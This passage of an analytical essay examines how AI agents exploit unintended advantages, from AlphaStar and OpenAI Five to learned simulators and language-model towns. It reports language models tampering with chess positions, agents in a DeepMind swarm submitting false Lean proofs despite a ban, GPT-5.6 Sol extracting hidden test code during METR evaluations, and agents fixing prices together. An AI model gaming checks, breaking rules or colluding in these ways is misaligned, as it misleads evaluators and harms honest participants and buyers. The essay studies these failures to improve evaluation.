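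Korzekwa then examined 15 replays of games between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but their peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350. He could not confidently identify any human who exceeded about 450 in combat without redundant commands or orders to buildings raising the count. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times, and every game it won included at least one burst of nearly 500. Korzekwa concluded that it had probably won through speed.

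He isn't an expert player, he decided by eye which moments counted as combat, and his software could misplace events by a few seconds. These weaknesses make the exact human limit uncertain, but AlphaStar's advantage in combat looks too large for them to explain.

DeepMind argued instead that AlphaStar must have won through better decisions rather than through faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the map. It had trained two more agents, one with the zoomed-out view and one that had to move a camera, and the camera agent became almost as strong as the other on DeepMind's internal ratings. But the comparison, as DeepMind describes it, changed only the view, so it provides no evidence about speed.

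In a live match in January 2019, MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that AlphaStar had lost as soon as DeepMind disabled one of its superhuman advantages. But the match wasn't a clean test of that advantage, because the prototype had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa calculates that agents with about that much training lost 94 percent of their training games against the agents that had beaten MaNa. MaNa had also had five games to learn AlphaStar's weaknesses.

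### AlphaStar on the public ladder

Later in 2019, DeepMind entered a new version of AlphaStar in StarCraft II's online league, under limits it had developed with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reported the results in *Nature*.

| | December 2018 matches | 2019 online games |
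|---|---|---|
| View | All visible units in full detail | Full detail only within a movable camera view |
| Most actions in five seconds | 50 | 22, not counting duplicates |
| Reaction delay | 350 milliseconds on average | About 110 milliseconds, plus an average wait of 370 between observations |
| Races and maps | Protoss only, one map | All three races, four maps |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Players matched by rating |
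| Result | Won 10 of 10 games | Rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players |

DeepMind (2019) said that AlphaStar now had "the same kind of constraints that humans play under". But AlphaStar still didn't use a mouse and could select any set of units anywhere on the map. TLO, who advised the team and co-authored the study, found AlphaStar's control excellent but not superhuman. He noticed it could miss things when he attacked in several places at once.

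AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. Its highest rating was 6,275, with Protoss, while TLO's was about 6,336. By the study's formula, a player with TLO's rating would win about 54 percent of games against AlphaStar's Protoss version.

The tighter limits may not fully explain the difference from the earlier agents' 5–0 win over TLO. TLO had not been playing his main race in those games, and the earlier agents had specialised in one race on one map. DeepMind had also changed how it trained AlphaStar.

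AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute (APM) online, depending on its race, compared with 234 to 317 for humans. Its highest speed was also below the human maximum for every race. But the human figures include repeated keystrokes, as TLO's did in December. The highest human figure, 4,199 APM, would mean 70 decisions a second if each action were a separate decision. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to compare an agent's actions with a human's.

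They also tested the limits in smaller experiments on a single map. Making agents use the camera reduced their performance, and so did sharply lowering the action limit. Surprisingly, raising the action limit also reduced performance. Vinyals and colleagues conjecture that agents allowed more actions may focus more on refining their control of units and less on learning varied strategies. The experiments measured performance against other agents, so they don't show how much speed helped AlphaStar against MaNa.

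### What OpenAI Five could see

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero and earns gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. OpenAI Five was five copies of a neural network that had learned the game through self-play.

At each step, the game sent OpenAI Five about 16,000 values, including the position and health of visible units, instead of screen images. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons. The researchers wanted to study planning rather than vision, and drawing every frame of every training game would have required many times more computing power.

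Berner and colleagues were careful to give OpenAI Five only information that a human could also get, but humans have to click on units and look around the map to find it, while OpenAI Five received it all at once. The researchers didn't believe this significantly biased comparisons with humans, but critics disagreed. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) quotes a Motherboard article that described the program's advantages as "basically cheating".

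Before a public match in August 2018, OpenAI slowed the program's reactions from 80 to 200 milliseconds. OpenAI saw no sign that this changed how the program played, and said the program's strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. The 2019 version reacted in 217 milliseconds on average. Berner and colleagues compare this with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds, but found little reliable data on Dota professionals.

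The comparison probably understates the program's advantage, because a human player must also look in the right place and decide what to do. Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who observed that even at 200 milliseconds the agents interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for humans.

### Five couriers, then one

A courier is a unit that carries items to a hero in the field. In the normal game at that time, a team shared one courier, and enemies could kill it. In OpenAI's early matches, every hero had its own courier, which could not be killed. Players still had to buy the items, but delivery involved almost no risk or waiting.

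OpenAI Five built its style of play around the free couriers. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the couriers constantly brought healing items, which let the heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. Both teams had the couriers, unlike the faster reactions, but OpenAI Five had trained with this rule while its opponents were used to the normal game. To prevent abuse, OpenAI's rules also banned using couriers to scout or to absorb enemy attacks.

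On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against a team of strong players, four of whom had played professionally (OpenAI, 2018). The humans won the third game, after the audience deliberately gave the program a bad set of heroes.

OpenAI then switched to a single courier that could die. After six days of training under the new rule, the program played two games at The International, Dota 2's main tournament, and lost both.

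These results may mean that the program had depended on the extra couriers, but its opponents at The International were also much stronger, and a third party chose the heroes. In August's first two games, the program had been able to pick its own. OpenAI did not believe that the courier change had caused the losses.

Synced (2018) reported that the program killed more heroes than the humans in the first of these games, 45 to 41, and won most of the team fights. It could evidently still fight well with one courier, but a program used to easy deliveries might do that and still manage the rest of the game badly. OpenAI reported no test of the same program against the same opponents under both rules, so the cause of the losses remains uncertain.

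In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which humans abandoned the game, it still won 99 percent. These wins show that the program could play at the highest level without a courier for each hero. But it had trained for almost eight more months since the previous August, so they don't show how much the couriers had helped it then.

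It still had other exemptions. A script controlled the courier and the order in which heroes bought items, and the matches used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

The couriers were probably not the only reason for the program's aggressive style, because the final version still relied heavily on large group battles. Berner and colleagues think the program's shaping rewards, which covered events such as heroes dying and players collecting resources, probably also influenced its style.

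### When an exemption replaces strategy

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by granting an exemption only during training. While AlphaStar was learning, the part of the system that estimated its chances of winning could also use the opponent's observations, but the agents never had this information when choosing their actions. In an experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, agents trained this way won 82 percent of games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22 percent for agents trained without the extra information. In *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent that had trained with the whole map visible did better against the built-in AI once the fog of war returned.

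Exemptions during the game are more controversial. Canaan and colleagues cite one defence of AlphaStar, that the research is meant to help solve real problems, so it is good if an agent finds strategies that exploit its advantages. This is reasonable if we want to know how well a machine can perform a task. But Korzekwa points out that we already know computers are fast, and he is more interested in whether they can make better decisions than people.

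Canaan and colleagues argue that no comparison between humans and AI can be completely fair, because the two differ in too many ways. They may be right, but we can still ask whether a particular exemption changes which strategies work. Reading a unit's health from a list saves a player effort but probably leaves most of the same strategies worthwhile. Superhuman control of units can win battles that a human commander ought to avoid, and constant deliveries let a team keep attacking when it would otherwise have to retreat. The last two exemptions remove some strategic decisions, so a win that relies on them is weak evidence that the agent could make those decisions well.

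## Worlds run by models, and language-model agents inside them

StarCraft, Dota 2 and Minecraft run on code that people wrote, so a developer can trace an exploit to a particular rule or omission. Some simulations instead use a trained model to predict or judge what each action does. No code in these simulations sets how many resources an action uses, so resources are deducted only when the model's output includes the deduction.

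### Fireballs that never form

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate a scene from the shooting game Doom, in which a single player dodges fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

They first recorded 10,000 games in which the player acted at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers, and whether the player was about to die, from the current frame, the player's action and a running memory of earlier frames. When the second network's predictions are fed back in as new frames, an agent can train inside it without running Doom.

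In early experiments, the agent found ways to move that, in some runs, kept the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball started to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish.

This can't work in the real game, where the program stores each fireball's position and direction, and the player's moves don't change them. The learned simulator has no such record. A fireball lasts only as long as the network keeps predicting it in the next frame, and each prediction depends partly on the player's action. Some sequences of moves lead to situations that were rare in the recordings, where the network predicts poorly and sometimes leaves the fireball out of the next frame. The agent learned to cause these errors and never learned to dodge, so its moves don't protect it in Doom.

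Ha and Schmidhuber note that they made the errors easier to find by letting the agent see the network's running memory. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

They made the trick less reliable by adding randomness. The network produces a spread of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature determines how often the simulator picks an unlikely one. They trained agents at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game.

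| Temperature | Average steps survived in the learned simulator | Average steps survived in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player acting at random survived 210 steps in Doom, so the agents with nearly perfect training scores did no better than chance.

But the top row, at a temperature of 0.10, doesn't measure the vanishing trick, because the monsters never fired whatever the agent did. The simulator almost always chose the most likely next frame, and a monster is unlikely to fire at any given moment. The agent had no danger to evade and so nothing to learn, but its training score looked just like that of an agent with a perfect exploit.

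More randomness helped because a sequence of moves that removed a fireball once might not do so again, so dodging was more reliable. But it also killed careful agents through bad luck, and at 1.30 the agents did worse in both worlds. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose sending the agent back into the real game, recording where it goes, retraining the simulator on those recordings, and repeating. This would give the network data on the situations agents seek out, but they didn't need it for Doom.

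Researchers can check a learned copy of a game against the original game, which they can't do with worlds such as Tierra. They run a transfer test, which measures a trained agent in a setting where the shortcut doesn't exist, and the test clearly shows the drop from 2,086 steps to 193. Worlds made of text usually have no original to check against.

### When the referee is a language model

Agents in a text-based world can claim to do anything, so some simulations use a second language model, a referee model, to decide what actually happens. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a software library for building such worlds. Its referee is called the Game Master, an idea borrowed from tabletop role-playing games.

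An agent in Concordia describes its intended action in ordinary English. The Game Master uses the state of the world to write a sentence saying what happened. It then works out how the event changed the "grounded variables", the quantities the experimenter chose to track, such as money, possessions or votes. Finally, it sends the agents their observations. Vezhnevets and colleagues consider these variables the Game Master's most important responsibility, and suggest that in an economic simulation it would "perhaps" stop agents from paying more than they have. How strictly the Game Master does this depends on how the experimenter builds it.

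Errors can arise if the referee writes the story first and updates the balances afterwards. Suppose Ana has 12 coins, and Ben, who has none, is selling a bicycle for 30. Ana's model writes that she hands Ben 30 coins and rides home. People often buy bicycles, so the referee treats this as plausible and writes that Ana paid and rode away. It then raises Ben's balance to 30 and, because balances can't be negative, sets Ana's to zero. Ana has lost 12 coins and Ben has gained 30, so the update has created 18 coins, and Ana has a bicycle she couldn't afford.

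If Ben then buys the bicycle back for 30 and sells it to Ana again for 60, they create another 30 coins. They could make as much money as they liked by raising the price each time.

A capable referee would usually notice that Ana is short of money, but that isn't enough if she can keep trying without penalty. If the referee misses one overspend in 50, an agent that tries once a day has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one purchase through in 50 days. The agent may be overspending by mistake, because a language model can lose track of its balance.

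Keeping the inventories in code prevents this. The purchase then takes three steps:

1. A language model turns Ana's sentence into a request that names the buyer, the seller, the item and the price.
2. Ordinary code checks that Ana has 30 coins and that Ben has the bicycle. Ana has only 12, so the code refuses and changes nothing.
3. The referee receives the refusal as a fact and describes it, perhaps by having Ben keep hold of the bicycle.

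If Ana had 40 coins, the code would move the money and the bicycle together, so neither could change hands alone. The referee still narrates events, but it cannot change a balance. Concordia allows this because parts of its Game Master can be conventional programs.

Some gaps remain. Ana might write that she finds a purse of 50 coins in the street. If the referee can make the code credit her, the world gains a source of money that its designer never specified. The referee still decides anything the code doesn't track, such as the hours Ana spends repairing the bicycle. Ana might also talk Ben into selling for one coin. The accounts would balance, and whether this is a fault depends on what the experimenter wants to study.

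A designer can also restrict what agents may attempt. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) describes a simulation built on Concordia in which agents choose their actions from multiple-choice answers. The designer can then attach a cost to every option in advance, but agents lose some of the freedom that makes language models attractive.

Some simulated economies don't keep balanced accounts. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), which simulates a town of 100 agents, notes that neither EconAgent nor EconSimulacra, the two earlier simulations closest to it, conserves money in each transaction. This gap makes it harder to tell whether an agent grew rich through trade or through a bookkeeping error, though it doesn't mean that agents in those worlds exploited it.

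### Agents that pay to think

In the Energy Society, described earlier, code tracks the energy of language-model agents and deducts some for every token they generate. Hansen and colleagues ran it with five small models, in two versions. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy in the competitive version and the group's total in the cooperative version. They repeated each setting five times.

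In the competitive version, the three smaller models survived all 30 days in every run. The two larger ones always shut down, after an average of 14 and 5 active days. They had earned back only 55 and 38 percent of the energy they spent.

When Hansen and colleagues removed the surcharge for model size, no agent shut down. They write in their abstract that the larger models spent more than they gained even without the surcharge. Their detailed results contradict this. Both larger models earned more than they spent in both versions, by 74 and 51 percent in the competitive one.

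Removing the surcharge also lowered the charge per token for every model. The size factor had been 2 for the smallest models and 3 for the largest, and it became 1 for all of them, so the charge per token fell to half its previous level for the smallest models and a third for the largest. The comparison shows what happens when the charge for computation is low, but it doesn't isolate the effect of charging large models more.

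The cost formula also gives an estimate of how many tokens the agents generated. In the competitive version, the largest model used about 10,000 tokens a day with the surcharge and about 10,200 without it. Token use by the other four models changed by no more than 6 percent. The surcharge determined which agents survived but had almost no effect on how many tokens they generated.

This is probably because the models weren't trained during the simulation. They knew how much energy they were charged per token and could read a record of recent days, but using a lot of energy on a habit didn't make them less likely to repeat it. Without training, an agent could evade the charge only by thinking of a way around it, so the Energy Society can't show whether agents would gradually learn to evade it, as the agents in Minecraft and StarCraft II learned their exploits.

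Agents could, however, live on energy that others had earned. In the cooperative version, donations made up 29 percent of one small model's actions, and the two larger models received 59 donations over the five runs. The larger models stayed active for longer, but some of the small models now shut down. The code deducts every gift from the giver, so this isn't free power. It was also a poor use of the group's energy, because the largest model earned back only 36 units for every 100 it used.

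In another variant, agents could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only one model did so, four times. This is weak evidence of restraint, because ruining a job did little to help an agent reach its goal of increasing its own energy.

Deducting energy for tokens revealed that discussion can do agents more harm than good. If discussion had used no energy, the simulation would have shown only its benefits. Each day began with a discussion in which agents recommended actions to one another. When Hansen and colleagues removed this discussion from the competitive version, agents chose the same job more often, about 21 times a run instead of 13, but agents using the two larger models stayed active for an average of 27 and 16 days, up from 14 and 5.

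### Theft in simulated towns

An agent can break a rule without avoiding a resource cost. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five simulated towns with ten agents each. Four towns each ran on a single language model, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents had to earn energy to survive. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the simulation included tools for prohibited acts such as arson and intimidation.

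| Model running the town | Recorded crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents were alive on day 16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All agents died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about four days |
| Mixture | 352 | Crime levelled off after seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising after 15 days |

A thief in one of these towns breaks the rules, but the total amount of energy stays the same because the victim loses whatever the thief gains. Tierra's hyper-parasites likewise took processor time from parasites without increasing the total. Ana, by contrast, broke no stated rule but obtained a bicycle that nobody had fully paid for. Emergence AI doesn't report any agent obtaining energy from nothing, so the crime figures are not evidence of a free-power shortcut.

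The two problems also have different remedies. If money appears from nowhere, the designer has to correct the accounts. If agents steal despite a rule against it, the designer can remove the tool for stealing or penalize its use. Emergence AI left such tools in place to see what the agents would do with them.

The crime counts are hard to compare because Emergence AI doesn't explain what it counted as one crime, and the towns lasted for different lengths of time. If all ten agents had stayed alive until the end, the Gemini and Grok towns would both have averaged about 4.6 crimes per agent per day, although one total is almost four times the other. A low count also doesn't mean that a town was doing well. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes, but they died because they didn't do what they needed to survive.

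Angelo's (2026) Fortune article on the results, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, had a headline that called Claude the safest model. Emergence AI was more cautious and said it was making no causal claims about the models. Its figures came from one representative run per town, and it said other runs gave different numbers but similar overall patterns. The Claude agents in its mixed town did commit crimes, including theft, which is a reason for caution. They may have been imitating their neighbours, retaliating or running short of energy, and the crime counts don't show which.

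### Winning without making a move

Experiments with chess and tic-tac-toe in 2025 came closer to free power. Researchers gave language models games they had little or no chance of winning legitimately, and some models tried to change the stored position or interfere with the opponent instead. Every change to the board is supposed to take a turn, but a model that rewrites the stored position gets the effect of many moves without using a turn.

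How often this happened depended heavily on the model and on how the researchers worded the task. In the tic-tac-toe experiments, the models only described what they would do and didn't act on it. A game that can't be won fairly is also an unusual test, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model would cheat when it had a reasonable chance of winning fairly.

### False proofs in a shared library

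*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a 2026 Google DeepMind study, found that some agents cheated on problems that agents could often solve honestly. The details here come from two summaries, The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*.

The researchers set 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple exercises to open questions. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board, send private messages and consult a shared library. The system automatically added every proof the grader accepted to the library. The researchers forbade cheating and warned the agents that any attempt to bypass the checks would earn no credit.

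In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems properly. Then one agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The text of the theorem stayed the same, so the grader did not detect the change. Within 27 minutes, agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

This broke the researchers' rule against bypassing the checks, and it let agents get credit for a problem without doing the work of proving it. Cheating also harmed honest agents, because a problem closed for good as soon as any agent submitted an accepted solution. An agent partway through a real proof could lose the problem to one that had done almost no work.

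The exploit spread mainly because the library handled false proofs like any others. Agents looking there for useful techniques found the trick, figured out how it worked and copied it into their own notes. Some later passed it on in messages. An agent could adopt the exploit by reading a file, whereas evolution had needed many generations to spread one and the hide-and-seek agents had needed millions of games.

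The Next Web reports how the researchers classified the agents:

- 9 percent dismissed the rule and used the exploit.
- 5 percent refused at first and then joined in.
- 24 percent refused and objected.
- 62 percent never noticed the exploit.

The widely quoted figure of 14 percent combines the first two groups, but most agents never knew about the exploit and so had no choice to make. Of the 38 that knew, 14 (37 percent) used it. Both figures depend on how long the run lasted, so neither measures a fixed tendency to cheat. The run ended when the problems ran out. With more problems, more agents would have come across the false proofs, and some that had refused to use the exploit might have used it.

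The agents that changed their minds gave reasons that fit the competitive pressure in the ore game, where an agent that practises honestly can be defeated before its skill becomes useful. Some saw problems disappearing while they used far more computation than the cheaters. One concluded that the threat of losing credit was a bluff, because it had seen others submit false proofs without consequence.

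Objections spread through the same channels as the exploit. One agent inspected the library, realised what had happened and privately alerted three others. It also filed bug reports and announced that it would stop proving theorems until someone restored fair conditions. Another confirmed that the exploit worked, declined to use it and posted a warning on the public board. Others asked the organisers to withdraw credit from the cheats and reopen the problems. Some agents, including a few that had cheated, proposed technical fixes.

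None of this stopped the cheating. The agents sent their complaints to an address that nobody read during the run, and they could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. An agent that submitted a false proof still received credit as soon as the proof was accepted.

According to The Next Web, the researchers say the problem goes beyond a faulty grader, because agents can look for new flaws faster than people can fix old ones. They recommend giving agents shared rules and graduated penalties. Clark makes the related point that open channels between agents also let people monitor them.

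A better grader would have stopped this exploit. It is uncertain whether penalties imposed by the agents themselves would have stopped it, because the study gave them no way to impose any. An agent that can strike out a false proof can also strike out a competitor's honest one, so this power would need rules. The study shows that some agents will look for false proofs and report them without being asked, which is a necessary first step. The Next Web adds that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

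### Many copies of one model

In the population example earlier, an exploit began with 1 percent of agents and took about 48 generations to reach half. If all agents run on the same language model, though, many may think of the same way to act without spending resources at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name for their branch of the code.

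In one of these experiments, agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity, and submitting a request apparently used none of their resources. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent acted sensibly on its own, since asking more often could only improve its chances, but the burden fell on everyone who shared the system. This wasn't strictly a free-power shortcut, because there was no charge to avoid, but even a small charge would have changed the incentive. At one unit per request, an agent polling at that rate would have spent 1,800 units a minute.

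Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Even if every sale in such a market were recorded correctly, buyers would not get the benefit of competition.

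The DeepMind agents were less uniform, although all 100 ran on one model. Some cheated, others objected and most carried on working. Each had been given a mathematical persona, and they came across different messages and files at different times. Anthropic also expects agents to vary more outside its experiments, where their backgrounds will differ. Agents that share a model may therefore not all take the same shortcut, but designers can't safely assume that a shortcut will start with one agent and leave time to notice it.

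## Do unpaid powers make agents more capable?

An agent usually scores higher after it finds a free-power shortcut. The higher score doesn't show whether the agent has also become better at foraging, fighting or whatever else the designer wanted it to learn. Exploitation doesn't rule out real skill, since Tierra's programs became much more efficient in a world full of parasites. To distinguish skill from exploitation, researchers have to change something and see what the agent can still do.

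### Taking the shortcut away

The most direct test is to patch the shortcut and score the agent again. An agent's dependence on a shortcut is the share of its score that it loses:

dependence = (score before − score after) / score before

The novice in the invented ore game gathers 0.5 ore a step. With a refund of 12 ore, it earns 1 ore a step by looping and falls back to 0.5 when the designer corrects the refund, so its dependence is 50 percent. With a refund of 20, it falls from 5 to 0.5, a dependence of 90 percent, although it is just as bad at gathering. An expert who gathers 3 ore a step but loops because the refund is 20 would fall from 5 to 3, a dependence of only 40 percent. Dependence therefore reflects both how much the shortcut yields and how little the agent can do without it, so researchers also need to report the score after the patch.

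They also need to state whether the agent may keep learning. Suppose the designer cuts the refund to 10 ore and freezes the policy of an agent that only loops. The agent keeps building and scrapping soldiers, earns nothing, and has a dependence of 100 percent. With a little retraining, it might go back to gathering 0.5. Testing a frozen policy shows only what the agent has already learned to do, so brief retraining is needed to find out what it can quickly recover.

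An agent with no skill may also score above zero. One of the agents that Ha and Schmidhuber trained in a learned copy of Doom survived about a tenth as long in the real game, which makes its dependence on the copy about 90 percent. This understates its dependence, because in the real game it did no better than a player acting at random. Subtracting the random player's score from both of the agent's scores before calculating dependence corrects this.

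None of this shows whether time spent exploiting helped or harmed later learning. To test that, researchers can patch the world, train the exploiter further, and compare it with a new agent given the same amount of training there. If the exploiter learns faster, it gained useful skills or habits from the shortcut. Neither the hide-and-seek transfer tests nor the work on the Minecraft glitch included this comparison.

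A transfer test has a different weakness. The new world usually differs from the old one in more ways than the missing shortcut, so an agent may do badly there because the world is unfamiliar. Moving an agent that never had the shortcut into the same world would show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

When a behaviour has several possible benefits, researchers can remove them one at a time, as Yaeger did when he took away the food that PolyWorld's corpses provided. This can mislead if either of two benefits is enough on its own. Suppose a colony needs 50 units of energy a day and can get 60 from corpses or 60 from free births. It survives the loss of either source, so each looks unimportant, but it would die if it lost both. Testing two benefits therefore takes four kinds of run, with both present, each one alone, and neither, and testing three takes eight.

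### Winning battles without looking

Researchers can also train an agent without the information that a skill requires. If it does as well as before, the task didn't need the skill. *SMACv2* reports such an experiment on the original SMAC battles, where each soldier is supposed to respond to what it sees. The researchers trained teams whose soldiers couldn't see enemies or teammates and knew only which soldier they were and how many steps had passed.

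The blind teams won about as often as sighted teams on several maps, including the easy ones. On others they did clearly worse but still won many battles. There were only four maps on which neither of the two training algorithms produced a good blind policy. On one of those maps, six Zealots have to block a narrow corridor against 24 Zerglings.

Blind teams could win because each map always started with the same units in the same positions and little in the battle was random, so a fixed list of orders that worked once would usually work again. These teams skipped the watching and reacting that the benchmark was meant to test, but they had no free-power shortcut, since every shot still took its usual time and carried its usual risk.

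The win rates above 95 percent that Samvelyan and colleagues reported on easy maps are therefore weak evidence that those teams responded to the enemy. The teams may still have done so, since the experiment shows only what a map requires, and a sighted team can use information it doesn't need.

The researchers also tried to measure this. A team trained with QMIX estimates how much reward it can still expect, and the researchers tested how well they could predict these estimates after hiding parts of the battle. With everything hidden except the clock, the typical error was only 5 to 10 percent of the average estimate for most of a battle. This result is less conclusive than it looks, because the remaining reward may depend mainly on how much of the battle is left. The clock would then predict the estimate well even if the choice between two targets depended on a detail that changed the estimate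 by a few percent.

The revised benchmark gives each battle a random mix of units and random starting positions. Blind teams found no good policy on any of its maps, including those where sighted teams often won. Hiding everything also added more error to the predictions, at least 12 percent of the average estimate on the new maps tested, compared with at most 7 percent on the old ones.

In a harder variant, only the first soldier to spot an enemy is certain to see it from then on, and a setting determines how likely each teammate is to see it too. Teams came close to solving some of the maps when teammates could always see the enemy, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when they never could. The missing information clearly mattered here, and the agents had not learned to make up for it by observing one another's behaviour.

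### Three estimates for one model

Researchers who test language models can't always fix a task and rerun it before they have to publish a score. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The set had more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

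METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated its cheating attempts.

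| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows when each rule gives the right success rate. A model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Counting the cheats as failures gives 20 percent, which would be right if the model could have solved none of the five honestly. Counting them as successes gives 70 percent, which would be right if it could have solved them all. Discarding them leaves two successes out of five, or 40 percent, which would be right if the discarded tasks were about as hard for the model as the others. In METR's case, discarding the cheats also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

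It would be a mistake to apply the dependence formula to the fall in horizon from 270 hours to 11.3, which would give about 96 percent, because METR changed how it scored the attempts, not what the model could do in them. A model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly looks weaker under METR's usual rule than it is. Repairing the tasks and running them again would give a better answer, if the model didn't find new flaws.

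METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It believed the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

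### Charging a robot for its energy

Adding a penalty to an action that used to be free shows whether an agent learns anything from the penalty. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, using a four-legged robot about as heavy as a medium-sized dog. They trained it in simulation to move at a target speed and deducted reward for the energy its 12 motors used.

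The robot learned its gaits without having them programmed. It walked at 0.375 metres per second, trotted at 0.9, and bounced at 1.5, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each bouncing cycle. The same gaits worked on a real robot. In simulation, the walk used 30.7 units of energy per metre, compared with 87.0 for a standard controller that did not directly minimise energy. At the highest speed the advantage nearly vanished, with the learned gait using 90.7 units per metre and the standard controller 93.9.

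Without the energy penalty, the simulated robot learned to tap its feet very rapidly at all three speeds. Rapid tapping wastes energy and can burn out real motors, so these policies were useless outside the simulation. This is the clearest evidence in this section that a free action can replace a useful skill, because the researchers trained the robot both with and without the penalty.

The energy penalty wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers kept the penalty but trained the robot on flat ground instead of slightly uneven terrain, all ten runs produced tilted, unstable gaits. A single policy trained for every speed learned only to walk and trot, although trotting wastes energy at high speed. It learned all three gaits only after the researchers trained a separate policy for each speed and used those policies as teachers.

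The charge also affected what the robot tried first. Early in training, it learned to stand still, and it began to move forward only later. The reward explains why. Leaving out small penalties for drifting and turning, each step earned

reward = 20v − 20·|u − v| − 0.04P

where v is the target speed, u the actual speed and P the power of the motors. The first term is a bonus for staying upright. A motionless robot has u = 0 and P = 0, so it earns 20v − 20v = 0. A robot that thrashes about without getting anywhere earns less than zero, which makes standing still an improvement for a beginner.

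At any speed up to the target, moving earns a reward of 20u − 0.04P, so it beats standing still only if the robot uses less than 500 units of energy per metre (20/0.04). If the reported energies are in joules, the trained walk used about 6 percent of that limit, so the energy penalty was mild. A penalty about 16 times as large would have made even the trained walk no better than standing still. Clumsy early steps use more energy, so a smaller increase might have kept the robot from learning to walk. Fu and colleagues didn't test larger penalties, but the calculation shows how a penalty can suppress the exploration needed to learn a skill.

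### Scarcity, competition and numbers

The robot's energy penalty was part of its reward. In *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019), the survival game mentioned earlier, agents instead use up stocks of food and water. Each agent starts with 32 units of both and loses one of each per step. An agent that never eats or drinks runs out after 32 steps, then loses two of its ten health points per step and dies after about 37 steps in total. The only reward is one point for each step it survives.

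A lone agent learned little from these charges, because survival was trivial when no other agents were eating the food. An exhausted food tile has a 2.5 percent chance of regrowing at each step, so regrowth takes about 40 steps on average, and the tile then provides five units. Feeding one agent indefinitely therefore takes at least eight tiles, and feeding 128 agents takes more than 1,000. As the population grows, agents have to search further and avoid competitors.

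Suarez and colleagues trained agents in worlds with maximum populations of 16, 32, 64 and 128, then put groups from different worlds together in tournaments. Agents from the larger populations always survived longer. Those from smaller populations did worse even when they faced no more competitors than they had trained with. The larger worlds also contained more separately trained groups, so we can't tell from the tournaments alone whether the number of agents or their variety made the difference.

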